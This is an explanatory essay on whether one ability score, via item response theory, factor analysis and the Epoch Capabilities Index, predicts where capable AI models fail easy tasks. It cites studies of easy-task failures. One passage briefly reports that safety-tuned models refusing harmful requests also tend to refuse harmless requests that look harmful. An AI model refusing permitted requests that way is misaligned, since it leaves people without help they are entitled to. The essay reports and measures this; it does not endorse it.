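# Can One Ability Score Predict Where Capable AI Models Fail Easy Tasks?

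## What a single ability score claims about easy tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Companies, researchers and governments use benchmarks to compare AI models, and they usually sum up each model's results on one or many benchmarks in a single number, called a headline score. The simplest headline score is the percentage of items the model got right.

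People tend to treat a model's ability score as more than a ranking. They assume that a model that does well on graduate-level physics can also copy a date from one form to another. Test theory, the statistics behind school and licensing exams, offers ways to check that inference, because examiners also worry that a candidate who does well overall may fail easy questions.

Two models can each get 70 items right on a 100-item benchmark while failing very different items. If the items are ranked from easiest to hardest, model A might pass the 70 easiest and fail the 30 hardest, while model B fails the 30 easiest and passes the rest. Both score 70%, because the score counts right answers without recording which items they were for. But anyone choosing a model for routine office work would want A and should be alarmed by B. No real model fits either pattern exactly, so the important questions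 are how far real models lean towards B and whether a better kind of score would show it.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the percentage with an estimate of ability that takes the properties of the items into account. Its standard form for right-or-wrong answers is the two-parameter model, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, trace to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968. It gives the chance that one test-taker, here an AI model, gets one item right:

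P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In the formula, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. The item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. When a is small, the curve is nearly flat, and strong models do little better on the item than weak ones. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to turn a(θ − b), which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1.

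Ability and difficulty share one scale. Statisticians estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A common convention sets the average ability of the models in the table, called the calibration sample, to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A model with ability θ = 2 is therefore well above average, and an item with difficulty b = −2 is easy for this sample. If that item has discrimination a = 1.5, even a model one standard deviation below average passes it about four times in five.

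For the strong model on the easy item, the weighted gap is 1.5 × (2 − (−2)) = 6, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−6)) = 0.9975. The intuition that a strong model will not fail an easy task therefore becomes a predicted failure rate of about 0.25%, or one in four hundred.

The predicted chance of failure depends heavily on the item's difficulty and discrimination. If the item lies two units below the model's ability instead of four, the chance of failure is 4.7%. If the difficulty stays at −2 but the discrimination drops to 0.5, it is 12%. Differences in discrimination of that size are common. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each.

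Suppose next that the strong model faces a thousand items, all with a = 1.5 and b = −2. The formula predicts two or three failures, and more than seven would be surprising. It can't predict which items the model will fail, because ability enters the formula only through its distance from difficulty, and that distance is the same for all thousand items. So a single score can predict failures only through difficulty, with discrimination setting how steeply the chance of failure falls as items get easier.

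Does an estimated ability at least separate model A from model B? Mostly not, and the algebra is short. The usual estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

Σ aⱼuⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where the sums run over the items, uⱼ is 1 if the model got item j right and 0 if it did not, and Pⱼ(θ) is the chance of success from the formula above. Difficulty does not appear on the left-hand side. If all items discriminate equally, the left-hand side is a constant times the number of right answers, and A and B, with 70 each, receive exactly the same θ. Hofmann and colleagues count it among the advantages of IRT that a right answer to an easy item affects the estimate differently from a right answer to a hard one. That holds when models sit different items, which is what their method arranges. When two models sit the same items,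 only differences in discrimination can pull their estimates apart. And even then each gets one number, from which the formula predicts failures piling up at the hard end. For model B that prediction is backwards.

### What the formula takes for granted

The prediction depends on three assumptions. The first is that one ability is enough to describe each model, and the second is that the chance of success on every item rises with that ability. The third, which statisticians call local independence, is that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item gives no further information about its success on another.

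The claim that success rises with ability is the easiest to check item by item. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models from weakest to strongest, asked each one every item 20 times, and flagged the items on which stronger models did worse by more than chance would explain. They flagged between 4% and 8% of items on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, depending on which six models they used. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they flagged between 48% and 58%. A flagged item may reflect a faulty question rather than a fault in the ordering of models, but the formula's smooth upward curve poorly describes what those models did on roughly half of GPQA.

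The other two assumptions lead to the two kinds of analysis that matter most here. Researchers usually use factor analysis to estimate dimensionality, the number of separate abilities needed to explain a pattern of results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between models on their eight safety benchmarks, and three dimensions accounted for 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, so a single safety score would have obscured this tradeoff.

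Person fit is how well a test-taker's pattern of answers, here an AI model's, agrees with what its estimated ability predicts. Model B, which fails easy items and passes hard ones, fits about as badly as a test-taker can. The idea comes from work with people, among whom poorly fitting patterns can be quite rare. *Child development with the D-score*, which applies a related one-parameter formula to developmental milestones, reports that 2.7% of 16,538 measurements of children exceeded the usual limit for outlying answers.

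The Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the best-known headline scores for AI, uses the same formula. It is published by the research organisation Epoch AI and combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to those two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treat a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, with a separate slope for each benchmark. They fitted this function to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They also say that one number does not cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

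The index gives each benchmark a single difficulty, and the slope represents the spread of easy and hard items within it. A model's index value can predict that it will score, say, 90% on a benchmark, but not whether the 10% it gets wrong are the hard items or include easy ones.

### Easy for people and easy for models

In the formula, b is an item's difficulty for the models in the calibration sample, but people who worry about easy failures usually mean failures on tasks that hardly any competent person would get wrong. An item is easy for models if most models in the sample get it right, and easy for people if most human test-takers do. The items that are easy for models and those that are easy for people overlap less than one might expect.

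Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models exam questions whose difficulty for students was already known, and used a one-parameter IRT model to estimate how difficult the questions were for the models. The rank correlation between the two difficulties ranged from 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. The medical correlation was low partly because nine in ten models could solve three quarters of the questions, which left little variation in their difficulty for models.

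The mismatch was almost entirely in questions that students found hard and models found easy. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, between 22% and 70%, depending on the exam, were solved by more than 90% of the models. Of the third that students found easiest, only 0% to 1.3% were failed by most models. This is reassuring about exam questions but less so about simpler tasks, because licensing exams don't include questions that anyone could answer. Counting the questions that most models fail also misses any that only one model fails.

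Difficulty for people and difficulty for models still differ when more models are sampled. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty for models on six datasets, using answers from 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset, and compared it with school grade, answer length, number of reasoning steps and similar measures. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on competition mathematics. These measures approximate human difficulty but don't record how people performed, so the comparison is less direct than the one with students. The match is better when people rate difficulty directly. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between the rated difficulty of mathematics problems and models' accuracy on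 them.

Another measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long professionals need for each of 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed these data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too. The exception was tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changed with length, so a two-minute task was on average about as hard for the models as a half-hour one.

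Someone deciding whether to give a model a task usually knows how easy the task is for people but has no estimate of b.

### Four ways to fail an easy item

When a capable model gets an easy item wrong, the cause may be a random slip. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model that nearly always gets an item right will occasionally miss it, and would probably succeed on a second attempt. The two-parameter model allows for such slips, which is why the strong model in the worked example has a 0.25% failure rate. But that rate approaches zero for very strong models, and some statisticians prefer a four-parameter version that caps the chance of success below 100%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) explains the cap as an allowance for accidental mistakes by able test-takers. With a cap of 98%, the strong model in the worked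 example would fail 2.2% of the time, nine times as often as before. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the extra parameters for guessing and slips were not worth adding on any of their eight benchmarks, but they ran their models with the randomness setting at zero, which should produce few slips. In either version, a single score can capture how often a model slips, but no score can predict which items it will slip on, because slips are random.

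METR's repeated runs suggest that fewer failures are random slips than the simplest account implies. That account treats every run as an independent draw, with odds set by the model's ability and the time the task takes a person. If it were right, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, which means a model that fails a task tends to keep failing it. Some of the excess may reflect tasks that are harder or easier for every model than their human time suggests, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that ability and difficulty together still do not fully describe how a given model performs on a given task.

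Most models fail some of the same items, often with the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more in their errors, as do models from the same company. A single score can capture these shared failures. If most models in the calibration sample fail an item, the fit assigns it a high difficulty, b, even if people find it easy. These failures are unsurprising once the difficulty is known, but the difficulty of a new task is unknown until a calibration sample has tried it.

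The two-parameter model has no term for a weakness peculiar to one language model. It uses the same item parameters for every language model and gives each one the same ability on every item, so such a weakness can slightly lower the ability estimate, but the two-parameter model can't predict which items it will affect. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 language models after removing overall skill. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. That model will miss questions its ability should let it pass because of which letter the right answer has.

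Finally, the item may need a second ability in which the model is weak, even though its main ability is high. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model that writes excellent code could therefore fail an easy item that depends on reading a picture. A single score can predict most such failures only if the two abilities rise and fall together across models, whereas a second score would measure the weaker ability directly. Unlike a peculiar weakness, a second ability affects many items and many models, so it can be measured in advance. Claims to have found one need some care, because Ali's answer-letter pattern also looked like structure beyond overall skill until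 he rotated the options.

### Three answers

Whether one score predicts where capable models fail easy tasks therefore depends on the mix of these causes. Researchers fall into three camps over what that mix is.

The first answer is that one score is enough, because models differ mainly in one general ability and the remaining failures are slips or items that are hard for models in general. Two models with the same score should then fail about the same number of items at each level of difficulty for models, and the failures that only one of them makes should show no pattern. The opposite answer is that no score is enough, because weaknesses peculiar to each model are common and a high score doesn't make them less likely. Failures on easy items should then cluster within a model, in places that neither its score nor other models' results would have predicted. The answer in between is that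 each model needs a profile of several ability scores, one for each kind of demand that tasks make. Failures should then still cluster, but around demands that someone could have identified from the task beforehand.

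## The case for one score: a general factor explains most benchmark results

People who think one score is enough point out that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Models that write good code, for example, also tend to do well on history exams and arithmetic. If this holds widely, a buyer who knows a model's results on nine benchmarks can mostly predict the tenth, and one number summarising all ten loses little information. The same reasoning seems to extend to easy tasks. A clerical task is another test, so a model near the top on every other test should be near the top on this one too.

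Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on quite different ones, and he proposed a general intelligence to explain it. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and found 0.73 among 12 tests of language models. By that measure, a model's scores on some tests predict its scores on others better than a person's do. Size may be part of the reason, since models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to have higher general ability, with a correlation of 0.54.

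### How factor analysis finds a general factor

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Sherescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores counts no more than the rest, and then computes the correlation between each pair of columns.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. That sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. Because each column has variance 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. Dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the share of the total variance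 its component explains.

Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8. The first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the other four are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 each. The first component then explains 4.2/5, or 84%, of the variance. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the first component would explain only 20%.

Principal component analysis covers all the variance in benchmark scores, including measurement error and variance specific to one benchmark, while factor analysis covers only the variance that benchmarks share. In principal axis factoring, a common version of factor analysis, the analyst estimates how much of each benchmark's variance the factors explain, replaces the ones on the diagonal of the correlation table with those estimates, extracts the factors again, and repeats until the estimates settle. With one factor,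 a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

Even random numbers give a first eigenvalue above 1, because some columns correlate by chance, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis estimates how large an eigenvalue chance alone can produce. The analyst shuffles the scores within each column, which removes any link between benchmarks, and computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table. After thousands of repeats, the analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding shuffled eigenvalues. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shuffled the results of 19 models on five benchmarks 10,000 times. The real first eigenvalue was 4.50, against a threshold of 2.06. The second was 0.35, against a threshold of 1.48, so he kept one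 component.

This is good evidence for a general factor, but weak evidence that there isn't a second one. The five eigenvalues add up to 5 and the first is 4.50, so the other four total 0.50. None of them could have reached 1.48, even if it reflected a real factor. When a study reports that parallel analysis retained one factor, we can safely conclude only that one factor is large. Smaller abilities may still exist, and an easy task may depend on one of them.

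### From three factors to one

Early evidence suggested more than one ability. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A three-factor model did best on a criterion that weighs fit against simplicity, and the three factors together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is predicting the next piece of ordinary text.

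The solution fitted badly with so few models. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and analysts usually want at least 0.95. It still offers some evidence against a single score, because models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at raw language modelling (−0.50), and one number would have hidden that trade-off. A defender of the single score can answer that hardly anyone deploys a model to predict raw text, and that the two more useful abilities, comprehension and reasoning, correlated at 0.51.

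Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample. In March 2024 they collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cut these to 591 by removing near-duplicates. Their 12 tests covered commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, though nine came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.99, and parallel analysis suggested one factor.

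But a model with only that one factor fitted poorly. It scored 0.814 on the Tucker–Lewis index, another measure on which 0.95 is the usual standard. Ilić and Gignac then let all 12 tests load on a general factor, let the knowledge and reading tests also load on a second factor, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to share additional variance. That version fitted well by most measures, and its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. So one ability can't explain all the correlations among the tests, but most of what the tests measure is common to all of them. The 65.6% figure deserves some caution because many models on Hugging Face are modified or merged versions of others, so even after the pruning, the 591 models are not fully independent pieces of evidence.

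The strongest result for a single score comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026), which analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 current benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The benchmarks included graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, and working at a computer's command line. Principal axis factoring and parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ran from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Models that did well on one benchmark therefore mostly did well on the others, even though the benchmarks differ widely in content. Safety benchmarks are a known exception, since a single dimension left about half of the differences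 in their scores unexplained.

Haznitrama and colleagues also tested models on less familiar tasks. They gave 10 models three tests adapted from clinical psychology and compared the results with each model's average on standard benchmarks. The combined score on the three tests correlated with that average at 0.86, roughly what we would expect if one score captured general ability. Yet one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with it at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Still, a new task can evidently correlate strongly with the general factor or hardly at all, and analyzing the existing benchmarks would not have revealed which.

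### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this regularity is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so the index relies on overlap. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B put A and C on the same scale.

Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero (*Included benchmarks*), then fits a two-parameter formula that predicts a model's score from its index value and the benchmark's difficulty and slope (*Methodology*). Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150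 on the index should therefore improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI originally fitted the index by least squares, which picks the values that minimise the squared errors. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty as a reason for the change. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, its scores near the ceiling also count, but they contribute little because the curve is nearly flat there, so a wide range of capabilities leads to almost the same score. The most informative benchmarks are therefore those where a model scores around 50%, and a strong model's few remaining errors on an easy benchmark hardly affect its index score.

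In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap equals about four months of progress at that rate. Smaller gaps are less meaningful because each score is uncertain. OpenAI's o3 scores 147, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits everything together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had it at 166 in October.

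Ho and colleagues compared actual benchmark scores with those implied by the original version of their formula. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, and 71% on those with more than 25. They also compared the index with METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. The combined score therefore predicted an outside measure better than most of its component benchmarks did, which is a serious argument for using it. However, the index and the time horizon have both risen steeply over time, and any two quantities that do so will correlate.

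Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, which show differences that the general index hides. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software by 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, six points above its software score, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. These differences are real but modest, as one would expect if a general factor explains most benchmark results.

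The index also has no pass mark. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test and warns that a score has meaning only in comparison with others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation would expect of an employee, including the two at the top of the index, so a model can outscore all others and still fall short of what a job requires. These were professional research tasks, which are far from easy, so the results don't show whether the index predicts failures on easy tasks.

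### Old models and new ones in one sample

A general factor can look stronger than it is when the sample mixes generations of models. For example, two benchmarks might be uncorrelated within each generation. If a sample pools two generations of equal size, and the newer one scores four within-generation standard deviations higher on both benchmarks, the gap adds 4 to each benchmark's variance, raising it from 1 to 5. The gap also creates a covariance of 4, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Five such benchmarks would yield a first component explaining 84% of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though neither generation has a general factor.

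Krakauer compiled results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. For the 19 models with complete results on his five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he subtracted the average improvement over time from every score, that share fell to 77%.

He also split the models by period and repeated the analysis within each period, using four benchmarks: MMLU, competition mathematics, grade-school word problems and short programming exercises.

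| Period | Models | Share of variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models began to specialise once companies trained some of them to reason at length before answering. The last row is weak evidence for this because it covers only four models. Four models allow at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the data, and Krakauer himself says that the two-factor pattern in that period is only descriptive. His second eigenvalue for the period, 1.88, is also too large to be right, because the four eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first accounts for 64% of that, leaving only 1.44 for the other three. The drop from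 92% to 80% comes from comparing eight models with seven.

Saturation may also explain some of the decline. When every new model scores above 90% on an old benchmark, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise, so correlations with other benchmarks fall even if ability is just as general as before.

Another of Krakauer's findings is weak evidence for specialisation, because his method would produce it even if models made no trade-offs. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component. Removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it elsewhere. When five scores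 of similar variance add up to zero, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 he found. The positive correlations that survived, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, are better candidates for a real second ability.

Defenders of the single score have a good reply to the pooling objection, since progress over time doesn't fully explain the general factor. Krakauer got his 77% figure after removing the time trend, and all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the median model was 147 days old and the middle half of the ages spanned only 99 days, so years of progress can't have produced their general factor. Differences in size could have contributed to it, though, because the sample mixed small and large models.

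Defenders can add that the gap between generations is a real difference in ability. Someone replacing a 2023 model with a 2026 one is right to expect improvement nearly everywhere, and a pooled general factor describes that choice well. It is less useful for choosing among the current leading models, which score within a few points of one another. Most of the variance the factor explains is absent among these models, and their remaining differences are largely ones it doesn't cover.

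### From benchmark totals to single answers

All the figures so far concern benchmark totals, and a total can be highly predictable when the answers in it are not. Let two benchmarks have k items each, and let every pair of items, within a benchmark or across the two, correlate at r. With each item's variance set to 1, the covariance between the two totals is k²r, and the variance of each total is k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between the totals:

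kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For 200 items that correlate at only 0.1, this is 200 × 0.1 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 20/20.9, or about 0.96. Adding up many items averages out what is peculiar to each and leaves what they share. A set of such benchmarks would have a dominant general factor.

One of those totals only weakly predicts a single further item. The covariance is 200 × 0.1 = 20 and the standard deviation of the total is √4180, or about 64.7, so the correlation is 0.31. The total therefore explains about 10% of the variance in a single answer. If half of all models pass the item, the half with higher totals would pass it about 62% of the time and the other half about 38%. Longer benchmarks don't help much, because the correlation can't rise above √0.1, or about 0.32.

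An item correlation of 0.1 is realistic. Ilić and Gignac report the internal consistency of their tests, a reliability measure that follows the same formula, so we can work backwards from it to the approximate average correlation between items.

| Test | Items | Internal consistency | Implied average correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | 48 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| European history | 44 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
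| Mathematical knowledge | 53 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Elementary mathematics | 41 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| High-school mathematics | 29 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 51 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The mathematics tests lie on either side of 0.1. The history tests are much higher, at least partly because the models' scores on them varied more, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, compared with 11 for quantitative reasoning. Mixing weak and strong models raises correlations between items just as it does between benchmarks, so the figures would probably be lower among strong models alone. The figures may also overstate the evidence for a single ability because, before the analysis, Ilić and Gignac dropped items from some tests when success on them did not correlate with success on the rest of the test. Test length matters in their data too. The average correlation among the six shortest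 tests was 0.63, compared with 0.73 among all 12.

Benchmark totals can also hide failures on easy tasks. Suppose every model, strong or weak, has blind spots that make it fail a random 3% of all items, with a different 3% for each model. On a 200-item benchmark, this lowers each model's score by about three percentage points, give or take 1.2. Scores typically differ far more than that between models, with an average standard deviation of 20 points in Ilić and Gignac's data. If two benchmarks would otherwise correlate perfectly, the blind spots would reduce the correlation to 0.996. This would barely change the results of a factor analysis, even though a strong model would be failing about 3% of easy items, twelve times the one-in-400 rate calculated from the two-parameter formula in the earlier example.

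Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, consider pairs of models, like A and B, that have the same average but fail at opposite ends of the difficulty scale. They conclude that an evaluation has to report both a model's average and how its success changes with difficulty.

None of this proves that capable models fail easy items. Low correlations between items can occur when ability predicts failures poorly, but on easy items they can also occur when it predicts them very well, because there are so few failures to correlate. Suppose 5% of models fail an item. If all of them are in the weaker half, the correlation between passing the item and being in the stronger half is just 0.23, even though no strong model fails. If the correlation is 0.1, then 2.8% of the stronger half and 7.2% of the weaker half fail. Those two cases look similar in a table of correlations,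 but for someone planning to run a strong model on 100,000 routine forms, the difference is between no errors and 2,800. The way to find out which to expect is to give strong models easy tasks and count their failures.

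## The case against: capable models fail tasks that people find easy

Several research groups have given capable models easy tasks and counted the failures, and some of them conclude that no overall score can guarantee success on such tasks. These groups accept that models have improved and that harder tasks still produce more errors. But people who can add ten-digit numbers rarely fail at two-digit ones, so we expect every gain in ability to widen the range of tasks that need no checking. These groups argue that AI models have become much more capable, yet there is still no range of tasks on which their answers can go unchecked. Wout Schellaert, of the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that language models are "becoming increasingly unreliable from a human point of view".

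In the two-parameter formula, a strong AI model's chance of success approaches 100% as items get easier. The objectors expect it to level off lower, perhaps at 90%, and to stay there even as ability rises. The four-parameter version caps the chance of success but sets that cap separately for each item. If the cap varies between AI models and is unrelated to ability, the ability score can't predict how often a model fails easy items.

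### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

The first large study behind this view was *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. It tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project, on questions from five domains. Seventeen of the 32 models were "raw", meaning their developers had trained them only to predict text. The other fifteen had further training to follow instructions or to please human raters.

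| Domain | Task | Measure of difficulty | Example, with the failure rate people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35% |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "efe": 18% |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | Near Toronto: 92% |
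| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgements of difficulty | Light through a diamond: 37% |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit a given text | Length of the text and amount of editing | Find the domain in an email address: 39% |

The percentages come from a survey. For each domain except science, which already had human judgements, Zhou and colleagues tried several measurable features of the questions and kept the one that best matched how hard participants expected the questions to be. They then fitted a curve that converts the feature into the percentage of average people expected to fail. They put each question to the models in 15 phrasings and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals or text that didn't answer the question.

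Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in almost every case, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where models would fail. But models didn't reliably succeed even on the questions people found easiest. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues also describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed when a user wrote "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeeded when the user wrote "3913 + 92 =".

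The failures also became harder to notice. Raw models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, whereas models with further training nearly always gave a plausible answer, so both right and wrong answers became more common. In a second survey, participants judged whether models' answers were correct. Easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which both the models and the participants made few errors.

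The lowest difficulty level is relative to each domain, so its questions are not always easy for people. Zhou and colleagues divided each domain's range into 30 groups, and the three locality questions they print as examples have expected human failure rates of 92% to nearly 100%. If those are typical, many people would fail even the easiest locality questions. The anagrams and simpler text edits are better evidence that models fail easy tasks. The accuracy figures also average over 15 phrasings, and the raw models were very sensitive to phrasing, so they probably failed some easy questions because they did not treat the prompt as a question.

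The study tested no models newer than 2023, and it left out models that reason at length before answering or use external tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in 2024 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how often models fail.

### Failures in newer models

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested later reasoning models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They generated problems that are tedious for people but not difficult, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a paragraph. With five attempts at each short paragraph, OpenAI's o1 solved all of them. DeepSeek R1, which also reasons before answering, solved 5%, and the other five models in that test solved between 10% and 30%. Models that otherwise reason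 well can evidently differ greatly on one simple task.

Longer versions of such tasks are weaker evidence. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). People also make mistakes on long, boring tasks. Malek and colleagues avoid this problem in their second experiment by making hard puzzles easy without changing their length. They edited 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make each answer obvious.

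One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but proving it takes ingenuity. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The models did well on the originals and badly on the easy versions, often repeating steps from the solution to the famous puzzle.

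A person who knew the puzzle might also miss the changed number, so some of these failures resemble misreading. But the researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings, replacing the chameleons with football fans, for example. Every model did better on these than on the easy versions that kept the original wording. The models could therefore often do the reasoning, but the resemblance to a familiar text caused them to fail. Someone rating how hard a puzzle is for people wouldn't think to include that resemblance.

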